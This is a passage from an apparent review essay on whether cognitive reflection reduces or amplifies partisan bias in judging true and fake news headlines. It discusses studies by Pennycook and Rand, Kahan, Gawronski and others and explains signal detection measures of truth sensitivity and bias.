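The partisanship result is also less clear than it seems. On the pretest scale, higher numbers meant that a headline favoured Republicans. If people used reflection to defend their political identity, the correlation would be negative for Clinton supporters and positive for Trump supporters. It was negative for Clinton supporters. For Trump supporters, Pennycook and Rand give −.17 in the text and .17 in the graph caption. If the caption is right, both correlations have the sign Kahan's account predicts, though with 44 headlines a correlation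 has to reach about .30 before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. The 44 also seem to be the 20 political headlines from Study 1 plus the 24 from Study 2, in which case the 13 used in both studies are counted twice.

An appendix to the paper supports the caption. In it, Pennycook and Rand analysed about 79,000 individual ratings to test whether the effect of reflection changed with a headline's partisanship. Trump supporters with higher reflection scores believed the most Democratic headlines less (a coefficient of −0.21) and the most Republican ones very slightly more (0.06). The difference of 0.27 was statistically significant (*p* < 0.01). Among Clinton supporters the difference was also in the direction Kahan's account predicts, but it was half as large and not significant.

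The corresponding differences for plausibility were above 1.1 in both camps, so plausibility mattered at least four times as much. The statistical significance of the smaller effect is doubtful, because the model did not allow the effect of reflection to vary between headlines, which tends to make results look more certain than they are. Still, the appendix does not support the claim that partisanship made no difference to the effect of reflection, since the estimated difference was small but in the direction the paper argues against.

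### The partisan gap that remained

Whatever their reflection scores, Clinton supporters found false news that favoured Democrats more believable than false news that favoured Republicans, and the opposite was true of Trump supporters. Pennycook and Rand suggest that this gap may come from different prior beliefs about what is plausible, and that analytic thinking helps people override those beliefs. They did not measure what participants believed beforehand, so their explanation of the gap is a reasonable guess.

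The second half fits poorly with their own headline analysis. If each camp's plausibility ratings express its prior beliefs, reflective people followed those beliefs more closely than others. They were more likely to reject headlines their camp found implausible and to accept those it found plausible. That looks like relying on prior beliefs, which the two researchers' 2021 review suggests good reasoners may do. *Lack of partisan bias in the identification of fake (versus real) news* (2021), their reply to a critic, repeats that partisan differences do not necessarily imply motivated reasoning.

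In the original paper, Pennycook and Rand acknowledge that plausibility is a good guide only when it goes together with truth, as it did in their headlines. In logic problems with valid but implausible conclusions, high scorers are less likely than others to let plausibility mislead them. The headline studies contain few cases where plausibility and truth differ, such as a false story that sounds reasonable or a true one that sounds absurd.

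They also tried to explain why reflection seemed to polarize people in Kahan's work but not in theirs. They argue that even very reflective laypeople lack the training to evaluate climate science, so thinking harder about it may not bring them closer to the truth. Kahan suggested to them that asking participants directly about accuracy may have made them more objective than they would otherwise be. People scrolling through Facebook aren't asked whether each story is accurate, so if Kahan is right, reflective people may judge partisan news less well there than they did in the studies.

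All these results describe averages. In *When Does an Individual Accept Misinformation?*, Borukhson, Lorenz-Spreen and Ragni (2022) used the same raw data to try to predict each participant's answers. They turned each theory into a formula for the chance that a given person accepts a given headline. The classical formula matched 65 per cent of answers and the motivated System 2 formula matched 55 per cent. A model with eight adjustable numbers matched 83 per cent. It was built on an account by the psychologist Jay Van Bavel that stresses identity and familiarity.

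The comparison was uneven because the classical formula included whether a headline was true, which participants did not know, while the motivated one had to guess whenever a headline had no politics in it. Predicting that everybody would reject every headline matched 60 per cent of answers, and predicting that everybody would judge every headline correctly matched 71, so neither theory predicted individuals well. Borukhson and colleagues also fitted the Van Bavel model separately to each person's 24 or 30 answers and then scored it on those same answers. This makes a high score easy to reach, so the model's 83 per cent does not show that identity matters more than reflection. The results suggest that a reflection score, even together with the truth of the headline, leaves most of the differences between individual readers unexplained.

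### Slanted headlines and whole articles

Fabricated stories may be too easy a test, because a plainly absurd claim is hard to defend even for someone who wants to believe it. Ross and colleagues therefore added hyperpartisan headlines, which report real events in a slanted way. Their headline about the Cohen affair began "Trump Says Stupid Things On Fox". A Clinton supporter could defend it because the event happened, but it gives almost no information about what Trump admitted.

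In June 2018 they tested 996 people from Mechanical Turk and 977 from Lucid, a survey company whose sample matched the American population on age, gender, ethnicity and region. About half of each group judged whether headlines described "an event that actually happened in an accurate and unbiased way". The rest said whether they would share the headlines. The table shows the correlations between CRT scores and saying yes to the accuracy question. "Democrats" here are people who preferred Clinton to Trump.

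| Kind of headline | Democrats, Mechanical Turk | Republicans, Mechanical Turk | Democrats, Lucid | Republicans, Lucid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concordant, false | −.36 | −.35 | −.21 | −.11 |
| Discordant, false | −.32 | −.50 | −.20 | −.23 |
| Concordant, hyperpartisan | −.04 | −.21 | −.10 | −.20 |
| Discordant, hyperpartisan | −.26 | −.32 | −.25 | −.15 |
| Concordant, true | .22 | .22 | .15 | .06 |
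| Discordant, true | .24 | −.21 | .12 | −.07 |

More reflective people were never more likely than less reflective people to accept false or slanted headlines that favoured their side. This finding from the earlier studies held up with harder material and in a more representative sample. In every group, more reflective people were also better at telling true headlines from false ones.

One result fits Kahan's account. On Mechanical Turk, more reflective Republicans were more likely than less reflective ones to accept true headlines that favoured Republicans, and less likely to accept true headlines that favoured Democrats. They were still better at telling true from false among headlines that favoured Democrats, but only because their belief in the false ones was lower by an even larger margin. The Lucid sample shows the same pattern, but it is weaker and could be due to chance.

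Ross and colleagues concede that these results are compatible with Kahan's theory, though only for Republicans. They offer several possible reasons, including their choice of headlines, prior beliefs, a stronger tendency to motivated reasoning among conservatives, and the presence of libertarians, who score well on the CRT and usually vote Republican. Democrats were not entirely even-handed either, since the reflective ones were clearly more suspicious of slanted Republican headlines but hardly more so of slanted Democratic ones.

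The correlations were generally weaker in the Lucid sample. Participants there did much worse on the CRT, so their scores varied less, which can weaken correlations. The result therefore need not mean that reflection matters less in the wider population. Ross and colleagues conclude that "reasoning helps more than it hurts" in judging headlines. Their data support that summary, as long as it isn't taken to mean that reasoning helps equally with both sides' news.

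Most people see news as headlines, but someone who reads the full article can also judge the writing, the detail and whether the story is consistent. In *The role of analytical reasoning and source credibility*, Pehlivanoglu, Lin and colleagues (2021) gave 12 full articles, half of them false, to 292 students and then to another 357. Each article stayed on screen for at least a minute. The students judged whether each one was real or fake and later took the three-question CRT.

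In both groups, high scorers were better at spotting the fake articles but no better at recognising the real ones. This matches the headline studies, in which reflection helped mainly with falsehoods. The researchers' analysis did not support the explanation that high scorers simply called more articles fake. They also randomly attributed the articles either to well-regarded outlets such as *The New York Times* or to outlets that students had rated as less credible, such as True Pundit. The source did not change how well students spotted fake articles. In the larger group, but not the smaller one, students with low CRT scores recognised real articles more often when the source was credible.

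The study shows that the link between reflection and spotting false news extends beyond headlines, though 12 articles are too few to cover many kinds of false news. Pehlivanoglu and colleagues did not examine whether the articles suited the students' politics, so the study provides no evidence on whether the link is the same for both sides.

### Other countries

The largest test of the general link used headlines about COVID-19, because the topic was relevant in every country. Arechar, Allen and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and combatting misinformation across 16 countries on six continents*, recruited 34,286 social media users, of whom 8,527 rated the accuracy of ten true and ten false headlines each. In every country, people with higher CRT scores were better at telling true headlines from false ones. After adjusting for age, sex, education and social status, an increase of one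 standard deviation in CRT score was associated with a 3.4 percentage point wider gap between belief in true and false headlines.

The effect is consistent but modest. The advantage was slightly larger for people who said that accuracy mattered to them when they shared news (4.9 points) and for those who valued democracy (4.5 points). Differences between countries were much larger, and participants in India believed false claims more than twice as much as participants in the United Kingdom. Arechar and colleagues found that the link with measures of cognitive sophistication was generally stronger in less corrupt and less collectivist countries. Their participants were online volunteers, though matched to each country's age and sex distribution. The headlines did not favour one party or another, so the study extends the claim that reflective people judge news better but does not test whether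 they do so whichever side the news favours.

More recent evidence from Italy supports the general link, using self-reports instead of a reflection test. Bertolotti, Catellani and colleagues (2026), in *Susceptibility to misinformation as a function of motivated reasoning and news topic*, asked 3,025 Italians how much they enjoy thinking. Those who enjoyed it less were worse at telling real from fake headlines about Ukraine, climate change or vaccination, and people with right-wing views also did worse. Self-reports show how people see themselves, though, and someone can enjoy thinking without being good at catching a tempting wrong answer.

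Faragó, Krekó and Orosz (2023), in *Hungarian, lazy, and biased*, replicated Study 1 more closely, with 991 people who represented Hungarian adults online by age, gender and region. Ten of the 30 headlines favoured the government of Viktor Orbán, ten favoured his opponents and ten had no political content. The overall correlation between reflection and discernment was .27, the same as in the American study. In both political camps, more reflective people were no more likely than less reflective people to believe false stories that suited their side.

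The two camps still differed in how reflection related to belief in false news. Among opposition voters, higher CRT scores went with less belief in false stories favouring the government (−.27) and, more weakly, in false stories favouring their own side (−.09). Among government supporters, reflection was almost unrelated to belief in political falsehoods of either kind (−.02 and −.01). A formal test confirmed that reflection helped opposition voters more (*p* = 0.012). Faragó and colleagues write that reflective voters in both camps rated false news as less accurate whichever side it favoured, but their figures do not support this for government supporters.

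Among government supporters, higher reflection scores went with less belief in false stories without political content, such as one about everyone being able to learn telepathy. The correlation was −.18, close to the −.23 among opposition voters. Reflection seems to have stopped helping government supporters only when the subject was politics. Across the whole sample, supporting the opposition predicted discernment on political news better than reflection did, with correlations of .30 and .21. On non-political news, reflection was the better predictor, at .28 compared with .06 for partisanship.

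Faragó and colleagues therefore favour the view that reflection and partisanship both matter and affect each other. They suggest that years of government-friendly media, which regularly carried disinformation, left government supporters less motivated to think critically about it. This would be motivated reasoning, but not the kind Kahan describes. They also cite research in Ukraine in which more reflective people judged news better, even among those who strongly favoured Russia, so exposure to propaganda may not be enough to remove the link between reflection and judgement.

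The same media could have had this effect without changing anyone's motives. A Hungarian who learned most of what he knows about politics from such outlets may find that a false story fits everything else he has heard, and thinking longer will not help him if the facts he checks it against are also wrong. Faragó and colleagues did not measure what their participants already believed or which outlets they followed, and they recommend that future studies separate media habits from party loyalty.

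## How can telling true from false be separated from favouring one's own side?

When someone marks a false story as true, researchers cannot tell from that answer alone whether the person is bad at telling true news from false or is lenient towards their own side.

Psychologists who study perception met a similar problem more than fifty years ago, when they wanted to know how well people pick out a faint signal from noise. They solved it with signal detection theory, which has since been used on other questions. Witnesses pick innocent stand-ins less often when they see the people in a police line-up one at a time than when they see everyone at once. A signal detection analysis suggested that this is because they become more reluctant to pick anybody, not because they become more accurate, as some researchers had concluded. Batailler, Brannon and colleagues (2022), in *A Signal Detection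 Approach to Understanding the Identification of Fake News*, cite this example and apply the same kind of analysis to headlines.

### Two scores for each reader

The analysis starts with a reader's hit rate, *H*, which is the share of true headlines he calls true, and his false-alarm rate, *F*, which is the share of false headlines he calls true. The theory assumes that each headline seems more or less believable to him, and that he calls it true if it seems believable enough. True headlines seem more believable to him on average, but some false ones seem more believable than some true ones, so he will make some mistakes wherever he sets his threshold.

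One score, d′, measures how far apart the two groups lie for him. The other, c, measures where he draws the line.

d′ = z(*H*) − z(*F*)

c = −½ [z(*H*) + z(*F*)]

The function z turns a proportion into a position on a bell curve, counted in standard deviations from the middle. Fifty per cent becomes 0, 84 per cent becomes about 1, and 16 per cent about −1. A d′ of 0 means a reader accepts false headlines as often as true ones. A c of 0 means the reader is as likely to reject a true headline as to accept a false one, and a higher c means the reader is more sceptical. Researchers calculate both scores separately for concordant and discordant headlines. Partisan bias is the c for discordant headlines minus the c for concordant ones.

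Suppose Reader A accepts 70 per cent of true concordant headlines and 40 per cent of false ones. Since z(0.70) is 0.524 and z(0.40) is −0.253, his d′ is 0.78 and his threshold is −0.14. He accepts 50 per cent of true discordant headlines and 22 per cent of false ones. Since z(0.50) is 0 and z(0.22) is −0.772, his d′ is 0.77 and his threshold is 0.39. He tells true from false about equally well for both kinds of headline, but his higher threshold for discordant ones gives him a partisan bias of 0.52.

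Reader B has the same two thresholds as A but is better at telling true from false, with a d′ of 1.2. Reader C is no better at this than A but treats both sides alike.

| | Reader A | Reader B | Reader C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts true concordant headlines | 70% | 77% | 60% |
| Accepts false concordant headlines | 40% | 32% | 30% |
| Accepts true discordant headlines | 50% | 58% | 60% |
| Accepts false discordant headlines | 22% | 16% | 30% |
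| Truth sensitivity (d′) | 0.78 | 1.20 | 0.78 |
| Partisan bias | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0 |
| Truth discernment, in percentage points | 29 | 44 | 30 |

B believes fewer falsehoods from each side than A does, but he is just as partisan. The truth-discernment scores in the bottom row do not measure partisan bias. B scores well above A, although they are equally biased, while A scores almost the same as C, who has no bias. A finding that reflective people have better discernment therefore does not show whether they are less partisan.

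B is exactly as partisan as A only if partisanship is measured with thresholds. In plain percentages, B's gap between the two sides is slightly smaller, at 19 points for true headlines and 16 for false ones, compared with A's 20 and 18. Signal detection theory makes assumptions about bell curves, but Batailler and colleagues point out that plain percentages also rest on assumptions. Percentages suit a model in which a reader either detects that a headline is fake or does not, with no degrees in between. Batailler's team prefer signal detection but cannot rule out that another model fits better. To check, researchers would need to ask participants how confident they are in each answer.

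The formula for c also can't distinguish a reader who holds discordant news to a higher standard from one who applies the same standard to everything but finds discordant headlines, true and false alike, less likely from the start. Both would get the same c, though the word "threshold" suggests a difference in standards. Batailler and colleagues raise this ambiguity about repetition. In older data from Pennycook and Rand's group, people who had already seen a headline were more willing to call it true, whether or not it was, and the lower c could mean either a laxer standard or a headline that now seemed more plausible. The same ambiguity applies to partisan bias, so the score describes a pattern of answers but doesn't show whether motives or prior beliefs produced it.

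### The 2021 exchange

In their 2021 review in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences*, Pennycook and Rand pooled 14 studies with 15,442 American participants. They looked at truth discernment, which is how well people tell true headlines from false ones, and at overall belief, which is the average of belief in true and in false headlines. Reflection made about twice as much difference to discernment as whether the news fit people's politics. Political fit made more difference than reflection to overall belief, and people believed news that fit their politics much more than news that went against them.

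Discernment was again somewhat better for news that fit people's politics, which Pennycook and Rand took as evidence against political motives. They concluded that political identity and politically motivated reasoning are not the main reasons people fail to tell true news from false.

Bertram Gawronski, a psychologist at the University of Texas at Austin who had worked on the signal detection reanalysis with Batailler, objected in *Partisan Bias in the Identification of Fake News*, a letter to the journal. He describes a complete partisan who accepts every story that favours his party and rejects every story that doesn't. The partisan would be right about true concordant stories and false discordant ones, and wrong about the rest. His discernment would be zero for both sides' news, so a researcher who compared the two would find no difference and might conclude that he had no bias.

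Gawronski therefore measures bias by how much more people believe news that fits their politics, whether it is true or false. In Pennycook and Rand's pooled data, political fit raised belief by about 0.70 standard deviations, the largest effect in their figure, while reflection raised the ability to tell true news from false by about 0.45. He accused them of dismissing a major factor that was plain in their evidence.

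Pennycook and Rand replied in the same issue with *Lack of partisan bias in the identification of fake (versus real) news*. They noted that Gawronski had not disputed their claim that reflection predicts discernment whichever side a story favours. They defined falling for fake news as failing to tell it from real news, and distinguished this from believing all concordant news more, whether true or false. They called the second pattern the "effect of political concordance", a term that doesn't imply anyone is reasoning badly. Gawronski had stressed this effect, but by their estimate the effect of truth was about four times as large, with people rating true headlines about 2.9 standard deviations higher than false ones.

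Much of this dispute is over what "falling for fake news" means. The two sides accept the same numbers, and they agree that when people more readily believe news that suits their politics, the cause doesn't have to be motivated reasoning. If falling for fake news means being unable to tell true from false, Readers A and C fall for it equally. If it means believing false stories that suit one's politics, A falls for it four times in ten and C three times in ten.

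Gawronski's comparison of 0.70 with 0.45 does not settle which factor matters more, because the two numbers measure effects on different outcomes. The first is a difference in belief between two kinds of headline, and the second is a difference in discernment between two groups of people.

Gawronski is right, however, on one substantive point. People can be better at telling true from false in news that suits their politics and still be biased towards their own side. Pennycook and Rand's 2019 paper wrongly treated this better judgement as ruling out partisan bias, and their review repeats the mistake. Their other evidence against Kahan's theory, that reflective people reject false stories that suit their own side, doesn't depend on that inference.

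The table also supports Pennycook and Rand's point that bias moves mistakes from one side to the other more than it adds to them. Shown equal numbers of headlines from each side, A accepts 31 per cent of the false ones and C accepts 30 per cent. A's bias therefore matters little if the only question is how many false headlines people believe.

But the experiments present equal numbers of headlines favouring each side, and people's news feeds may not. If nine in ten of the stories that reach A favour his party, he accepts 38 per cent of the false ones, while C still accepts 30. Whatever the mix, A's errors lean towards his own party, since he tends to believe false stories that favour it and disbelieve true ones that favour the other. That bias matters a great deal in a political argument but hardly affects a discernment score.

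### How large is the bias?

Batailler and colleagues reanalysed the data from Pennycook and Rand's two 2019 studies, calculating each participant's d′ and threshold for each side's headlines. They counted ratings in the upper part of the four-point accuracy scale as "true" and the rest as "false". In both studies people had a lower threshold for judging news true when it agreed with their politics, so there was partisan bias in the data that Pennycook and Rand had used to argue that people are lazy and not biased.

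In the two studies combined, concordance accounted for about 4 per cent of the variation in thresholds, and reflection for 2.6 per cent of the variation in d′. Only the effect of concordance came close to the conventional benchmark for a medium-sized effect in psychology. The gap between the two was large in Study 1 (8.8 per cent against 3.7) but slight in Study 2 (2.8 against 2.2), so these data do not support a firm ranking of the two effects. The bias towards concordant news was somewhat stronger among Republicans than among Democrats.

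Reflective people reject more false headlines partly because they are more sceptical of news in general. In Study 2, people with higher CRT scores had a higher threshold for accepting news, whether true or false. This effect was very small, explaining well under 1 per cent of the variation. Reflective people also had a higher d′, meaning they were better at telling true headlines from false ones.

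These scores are rough for any one person. In Study 1 each reader saw only five true and five false headlines from each side, so a hit rate could only be 0, 20, 40, 60, 80 or 100 per cent. The formulas also fail at 0 and 100 per cent, where z is infinite, so researchers have to use a correction that pulls extreme scores towards the middle. Batailler and colleagues warn that results from so few headlines may not hold for other headlines.

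*Truth Sensitivity and Partisan Bias in Responses to Misinformation* (Gawronski, Ng and Luke, 2023) reports four preregistered experiments with 2,423 Americans from the online panel Prolific, about half Democrats and half Republicans. Each participant read 60 headlines, 15 for each combination of true or false and pro-Democratic or pro-Republican. In a pilot study, people of both political leanings had rated how strongly each headline favoured a party and how familiar it was. The researchers kept only headlines that both groups saw as clearly partisan, and matched the true and false sets across the parties for familiarity.

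They also removed the outlet's name. In most earlier studies, true headlines came with a mainstream source and false ones with a dubious source, so a participant could score well by trusting familiar outlets without judging the claims.

Partisan bias was large in all four experiments, for judgements of truth and decisions about sharing. In the last one, the 289 people who judged whether headlines were true had an average d′ of 0.58 for concordant headlines and 0.55 for discordant ones. Their thresholds were −0.23 and 0.57 respectively, which gives a bias of 0.80, 1.5 times Reader A's. A reader with those scores would accept 70 per cent of true and 48 per cent of false concordant headlines, and 38 per cent of true and 20 per cent of false discordant ones.

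People's bias was almost unrelated to their sensitivity (d′) in judging truth, with correlations from −.02 to .17 across the experiments. In the first experiment, people who thought they were good at recognising made-up news were better than others at telling true from false, but they were also more biased.

Gawronski and colleagues then tested whether bias or d′ better predicts who believes falsehoods. They calculated both scores from half of the headlines and used them to predict belief in the false headlines in the other half, so that no answer was used both to make a prediction and to test it. More biased people believed more concordant falsehoods, with standardised coefficients of about 0.4. The coefficients for d′ were close to zero for concordant falsehoods and about −0.1 for discordant ones. The researchers concluded that bias predicts susceptibility to misinformation more strongly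 and reliably than d′ does.

This conclusion needs the same qualification as Gawronski's letter. More biased people also believed fewer discordant falsehoods, by nearly the same margin (coefficients of −0.40 and −0.34). The two effects almost cancel, so in a balanced set of headlines the most biased people did not believe many more falsehoods than the rest. The weak result for d′ also does not mean that skill is unimportant. Half of the set contains only seven or eight headlines of each kind, which is few for estimating d′, and if these participants differed little in skill, measurement error could have hidden much of its effect.

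In the first three experiments, half of the participants said whether they would share each headline instead of whether it was true. They said yes to fewer headlines than the participants who judged truth, but were about as likely to share false headlines as true ones. In two of the experiments their partisan bias was as large as in judgements of truth, and in the other it was somewhat smaller.

In the fourth experiment, everyone decided whether to share headlines, and half of them first had to say whether each headline was true. Judging truth first raised d′ only slightly but cut partisan bias in sharing from 0.88 to 0.48. It made people more reluctant to share anything, especially their own side's news. A truth-discernment score would have reflected the small rise in d′ but not the larger drop in bias.

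### When politics outweighs truth

In their review, Pennycook and Rand wrote that people typically believe true discordant news much more than false concordant news, and summed this up as "politics does not trump truth". Researchers can check this claim with the formulas, because a reader accepts false concordant headlines more often than true discordant ones whenever his partisan bias is larger than his average d′. For Reader A, bias is 0.52 and d′ is 0.78, so he believes true news from the other side (50 per cent) more often than false news from his own (40 per cent). In the fourth experiment by Gawronski and colleagues, bias was 0.80 and d′ about 0.56, so the average participant believed false concordant news more often than true discordant news.

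Schwalbe, Joseff and colleagues (2024), in *When politics trumps truth*, recruited American adults online to match the census and split them into two samples. They explored the first freely, registered the predictions it suggested, and tested them on the second. The main analysis of the second sample covers about 860 people who supported or opposed Donald Trump. Each person read 16 headlines and rated how likely the events were to be true, from 1 to 5. Eight of the headlines were about Trump, drawn from a set of 24, of which half were real. The researchers wrote the fake ones themselves, some fairly believable and some outlandish, so participants could not have seen them before.

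People rated concordant headlines 1.17 points higher than discordant ones, and real headlines only 0.51 points higher than fake ones. In a model that allowed for differences between people and between headlines, concordance had 2.2 times as large an effect as truth. False headlines that suited a reader's view of Trump scored 0.65 points higher on average than true ones that did not. Schwalbe and colleagues' signal detection analysis found an average d′ of 0.34 and thresholds for concordant and discordant headlines about 0.70 apart. Those scores are very rough because each person rated so few headlines, but they agree with the ratings.

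The concordance effect was larger for real headlines (1.27 points) than for fake ones (1.07 points). The researchers took this to mean that people resist unwelcome truths even more than they accept welcome falsehoods, and Stanford University's *New study shows that partisanship trumps truth* reported it in those terms. But the same figures mean that the gap in belief between true and false stories was 0.20 points wider for concordant news, which matches Pennycook and Rand's result. They interpreted that result as better discernment for concordant news, and the figures fit both interpretations.

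The size of the truth effect depended heavily on how believable the fakes were. In the first sample, people rated real headlines 0.84 points higher than the outlandish fakes but only 0.14 points higher than the believable ones. If Schwalbe and colleagues had written only outlandish stories, the truth effect would have been much closer in size to the effect of political concordance, and if they had written only believable ones, it would have been very small. Even so, people in the first sample rated outlandish stories that suited their politics slightly higher than true stories that did not.

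All the real headlines were also about Trump's performance and policies, while nine of the twelve fake ones were about his character. The estimated effect of truth may therefore partly reflect this difference in subject. The estimated effect of concordance is less likely to have this problem, because each headline fitted some people's politics and went against others'. As a further check, the 63 people in the first sample who neither supported nor opposed Trump judged the favourable and unfavourable headlines equally likely to be true.

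Differences in the headlines probably explain most of the conflict between the teams. In the studies that Pennycook and Rand pooled, people's belief in a headline was about 0.70 standard deviations higher when it matched their politics, and in Schwalbe's two samples it was nearly 1 higher. These effects are fairly close, given that the teams calculated them differently. The effects of truth differ much more, at 2.9 standard deviations in the pooled studies and about 0.7 in Schwalbe's first sample. Pennycook and Rand took their false headlines from fact-checking sites and showed them with their sources, which made the fakes easier to recognise. Gawronski and colleagues removed the sources and left out true stories that seemed too widely known. Schwalbe and colleagues invented fakes, so nobody could have heard them debunked. A sizeable partisan bias appeared with all three sets of headlines,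 but none is a random sample of the news people see online, so it remains unknown whether politics outweighs truth there.

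## Are people with high reflection scores less partisan, or more?

Reflective people have better judgement, but that does not show they are less partisan. Researchers can only find out by comparing reflection scores with partisan bias itself. Few have done so, and their results conflict on whether bias rises or falls with reflection.

### Comparing the two scores

Hubeny, Nahon and colleagues (2025), in *Who Falls for Misinformation and Why?*, gave people a seven-question CRT and then asked them to judge 80 claims as true or false. In the first study, 274 Americans, split almost evenly between the parties, judged political headlines. In the second, 222 people, most of them British, judged claims about COVID-19 vaccines, and bias meant favouring claims that suited one's attitude to the vaccines. Each person judged 20 claims of each kind, which makes individual scores more precise than in studies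 with five.

The table shows how CRT scores correlated with each measure.

| Measure | Political headlines | Vaccine claims |
|---|---|---|
| Share of false claims accepted | −.19 | −.27 |
| Truth sensitivity (d′) | .30 | .32 |
| Acceptance threshold (c) | .02 | −.01 |
| Partisan bias | .11 | −.12 |

High scorers believed fewer falsehoods in both studies because they were better at telling true claims from false ones (sensitivity). They were not more sceptical in general (bias), and neither study's correlation between reflection and bias differs reliably from zero. Poor measurement does not explain why reflection predicted sensitivity but not bias, since the bias scores were about as reliable (.75 and .70) as the sensitivity scores (.68 and .85).

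With so few participants, though, the correlation of .11 could be anything from about zero to .23, and the one of −.12 anything from −.25 to about zero. The two also differ by more than chance usually produces (*p* is about .01). So reflection may be linked to slightly more bias on party politics and slightly less on vaccines.

Hubeny and colleagues measured 14 other traits. They had expected ten of the 15 to predict bias, partly on the theory that people judge news to protect their place in a group. If so, people with a strong need to belong should favour their own side more. In both studies they favoured it slightly less, and that link was no longer reliable after adjusting for party or vaccine attitude. The researchers concluded that none of the 15 traits reliably predicted bias across the two topics.

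The registered report *Understanding belief in political statements using a model-driven experimental approach* used a much larger sample of 1,353 Argentines who planned to vote for one of the two main coalitions. They judged 30 statements by politicians, half of which the fact-checking organisation Chequeado had found to be false. The statements appeared without the name of a news outlet. A separate group of 1,210 people had rated how well each statement fitted the views of each coalition's voters, which let the researchers measure concordance on a scale instead of sorting statements into friendly and unfriendly.

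Concordance had a large effect, raising belief in a statement by 0.66 for each standard deviation of concordance. The model measures belief in standard deviations, as d′ does. Concordance also improved discernment, but only by 0.08. Its effect on belief was slightly stronger for people with higher CRT scores, at 0.663 for an average scorer and 0.679 for someone one standard deviation above average. The model gave a 92 per cent probability that this increase was above zero, short of the 95 per cent threshold the researchers had set in advance. Even at the top of the estimated range, the effect for the better scorer would be only 0.70.

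The researchers had checked with simulated data that 1,200 participants would be enough to detect a small amplification. But they mistakenly used the three-question CRT instead of the more sensitive six-question version they had planned. Reflection also did not reliably improve discernment in this sample, although it has in nearly every headline study. The volunteers were 58 years old on average, and the model adjusted for numeracy, which overlaps with the CRT. The measure of reflection may have been too weak here to reveal much.

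In a UK study, *Mind over bias*, Borghi, Tappin and colleagues (2026) had 504 people rate 4,963 news messages between them, and found motivated reasoning on several subjects, political and non-political. They concluded that its association with reflection was probably small and, on political subjects, more likely to be negative than positive. Their results for inhibitory control, the ability to hold back an automatic response, were inconclusive.

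Earlier work on American headlines had mostly found no evidence that reflection amplifies partisan bias. *Time pressure reduces misinformation discrimination ability but does not alter response bias* reports that Batailler and colleagues looked for this effect when they reanalysed the 2019 headline studies and did not find it. The survey *Distractions, analytical thinking and falling for fake news* reports that Ross and colleagues found no sign that reflective people were keener than others to pass on messages that suited their politics.

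### A wider gap in the pooled American data

The best evidence that reflection amplifies partisan bias comes from Sultan, Tump and colleagues (2024), in *Susceptibility to online misinformation*. They collected the raw answers from 31 American experiments, 256,337 judgements by 11,561 people, and fitted a single signal detection model to them all. They use "motivated reflection" to mean the pattern Kahan's theory implies, in which people who think more analytically are more biased toward news that fits their politics.

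Participants were more likely to call a headline true when it suited their politics, with an effect of 0.29. This effect increased by 0.16 with higher scores on the Cognitive Reflection Test (95 per cent interval 0.09 to 0.24). Both numbers are for an increase of two standard deviations, such as from one below the average to one above it. The effect of political fit was therefore about 0.21 for people one standard deviation below the average test score and about 0.37 for people one above it.

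The table below uses the coefficients to estimate how often a typical low or high scorer would call each kind of headline true. These percentages appear to support Kahan less strongly than the increase of three quarters does. Here, concordant and discordant headlines are one standard deviation more or less friendly to the reader's side than the average headline.

| Kind of headline | Low reflection | High reflection |
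|---|---|---|
| Concordant, true | 73% | 80% |
| Concordant, false | 39% | 23% |
| Discordant, true | 64% | 66% |
| Discordant, false | 33% | 15% |

The gap between belief in one's own side's news and belief in the other side's was wider among high scorers than among low scorers, at 14 points versus 9 for true headlines and 8 versus 6 for false ones. But high scorers believed far fewer of their own side's false headlines than low scorers did, although Kahan's theory predicts they would believe more. They also believed the other side's true headlines about as often as low scorers did, although the theory predicts they would believe fewer. The gap was wider mainly because high scorers gained more from thinking about some headlines than about others.

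The wider gap may have a less political cause. By the same coefficients, d′ was also about three quarters higher for high scorers (1.52) than for low scorers (0.86). Both d′ and partisan bias are measured in units of the random variation in how believable headlines seem to a reader. Someone who clicks through the task quickly will score low on both, because neither the truth of a headline nor its politics has much influence on his answers. If low scorers answer more haphazardly, reflection will seem to amplify partisan bias even when high scorers are no keener to favour their side.

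The close match between the two increases could be luck, because the estimate of amplification is imprecise. But other results also fit the idea. In Argentina, reflection barely changed either discernment or bias. One trait Hubeny measured was a tendency to find profound meaning in randomly generated sentences, which suggests uncritical answering. People who scored high on it showed less partisan bias on political headlines (a correlation of −.25) and, after an adjustment for their attitude, less bias on vaccines (−.15). However, reflective people in the vaccine study had a higher d′ and, if anything, less bias, which fits the idea less well.

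Eight of the 31 pooled experiments had no CRT scores, so Sultan and colleagues filled in the average. Sixteen had no ratings of which party a headline favoured, so the researchers had GPT-4 classify all the headlines. Its classifications matched their own in 88 per cent of the cases they checked. They advise caution about motivated reflection because the effect is modest. They also note that small samples cannot fully explain why other studies missed it, since some large, representative studies found no effect.

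### Does the subject make the difference?

Kahan's experiments dealt with climate change and gun control, while Pennycook and Rand used stories such as the one about Clinton being drunk on election night. *Rethinking the Link Between Cognitive Reflection and Susceptibility to Misinformation*, a preprint on PsyArXiv, proposes that this difference explains their conflicting results. It distinguishes hard news, which is about policy, from soft news, which is sensational or about personalities. The researchers added ratings of how hard or soft each item was to data from existing studies, then ran one experiment in the United States and another in Greece.

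In the pooled data and in both experiments, more reflective people showed more political bias with hard news but not with soft news. They were also better at telling true from false news of both kinds in the pooled data, but not consistently in the experiments. A good reasoner can dispute details of a policy story, such as the choice of years or the size of a sample, but has very little to dispute in a story about a drunken candidate. If this is right, the headline studies tested Kahan's theory on material where it was unlikely to hold.

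Some evidence on policy questions goes against the idea that reflection amplifies partisan bias. Stagnaro and colleagues tested a national sample on policy issues and found that bias did not grow with numeracy, although participants read tables, not news. The statements in the Argentine study came from politicians and were much closer to hard news than to gossip, and any amplification was tiny.

The largest study of difficult material, *Sorting fact from fiction when reasoning is motivated* (Cefala, Kartal and colleagues, 2026), gives a mixed answer. The researchers surveyed 3,682 people in Austria, Germany and the UK. They measured ability with education and Raven's matrices, a set of visual puzzles, so their results are about cognitive ability more broadly and not reflection as the CRT measures it. They used people's opinions on each subject, instead of party labels, to decide which answers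 suited them.

Participants answered 16 questions with two options each, most of them on immigration, climate change, inequality or science. One asked British participants whether the latest census had put the Muslim share of the population above 20 per cent. The correct answer was no. The average score was 50.5 per cent, about what guessing would give. People scored 40.5 per cent when the correct answer went against their opinions, and 18 points higher when it suited them.

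People who scored higher on the 12-puzzle test were more accurate but about as biased as everyone else. Each extra point went with about one more percentage point of accuracy, whether the answer was welcome or not, so the 18-point gap in accuracy between welcome and unwelcome answers stayed the same. More education may have narrowed the gap slightly, but that result was only marginally significant.

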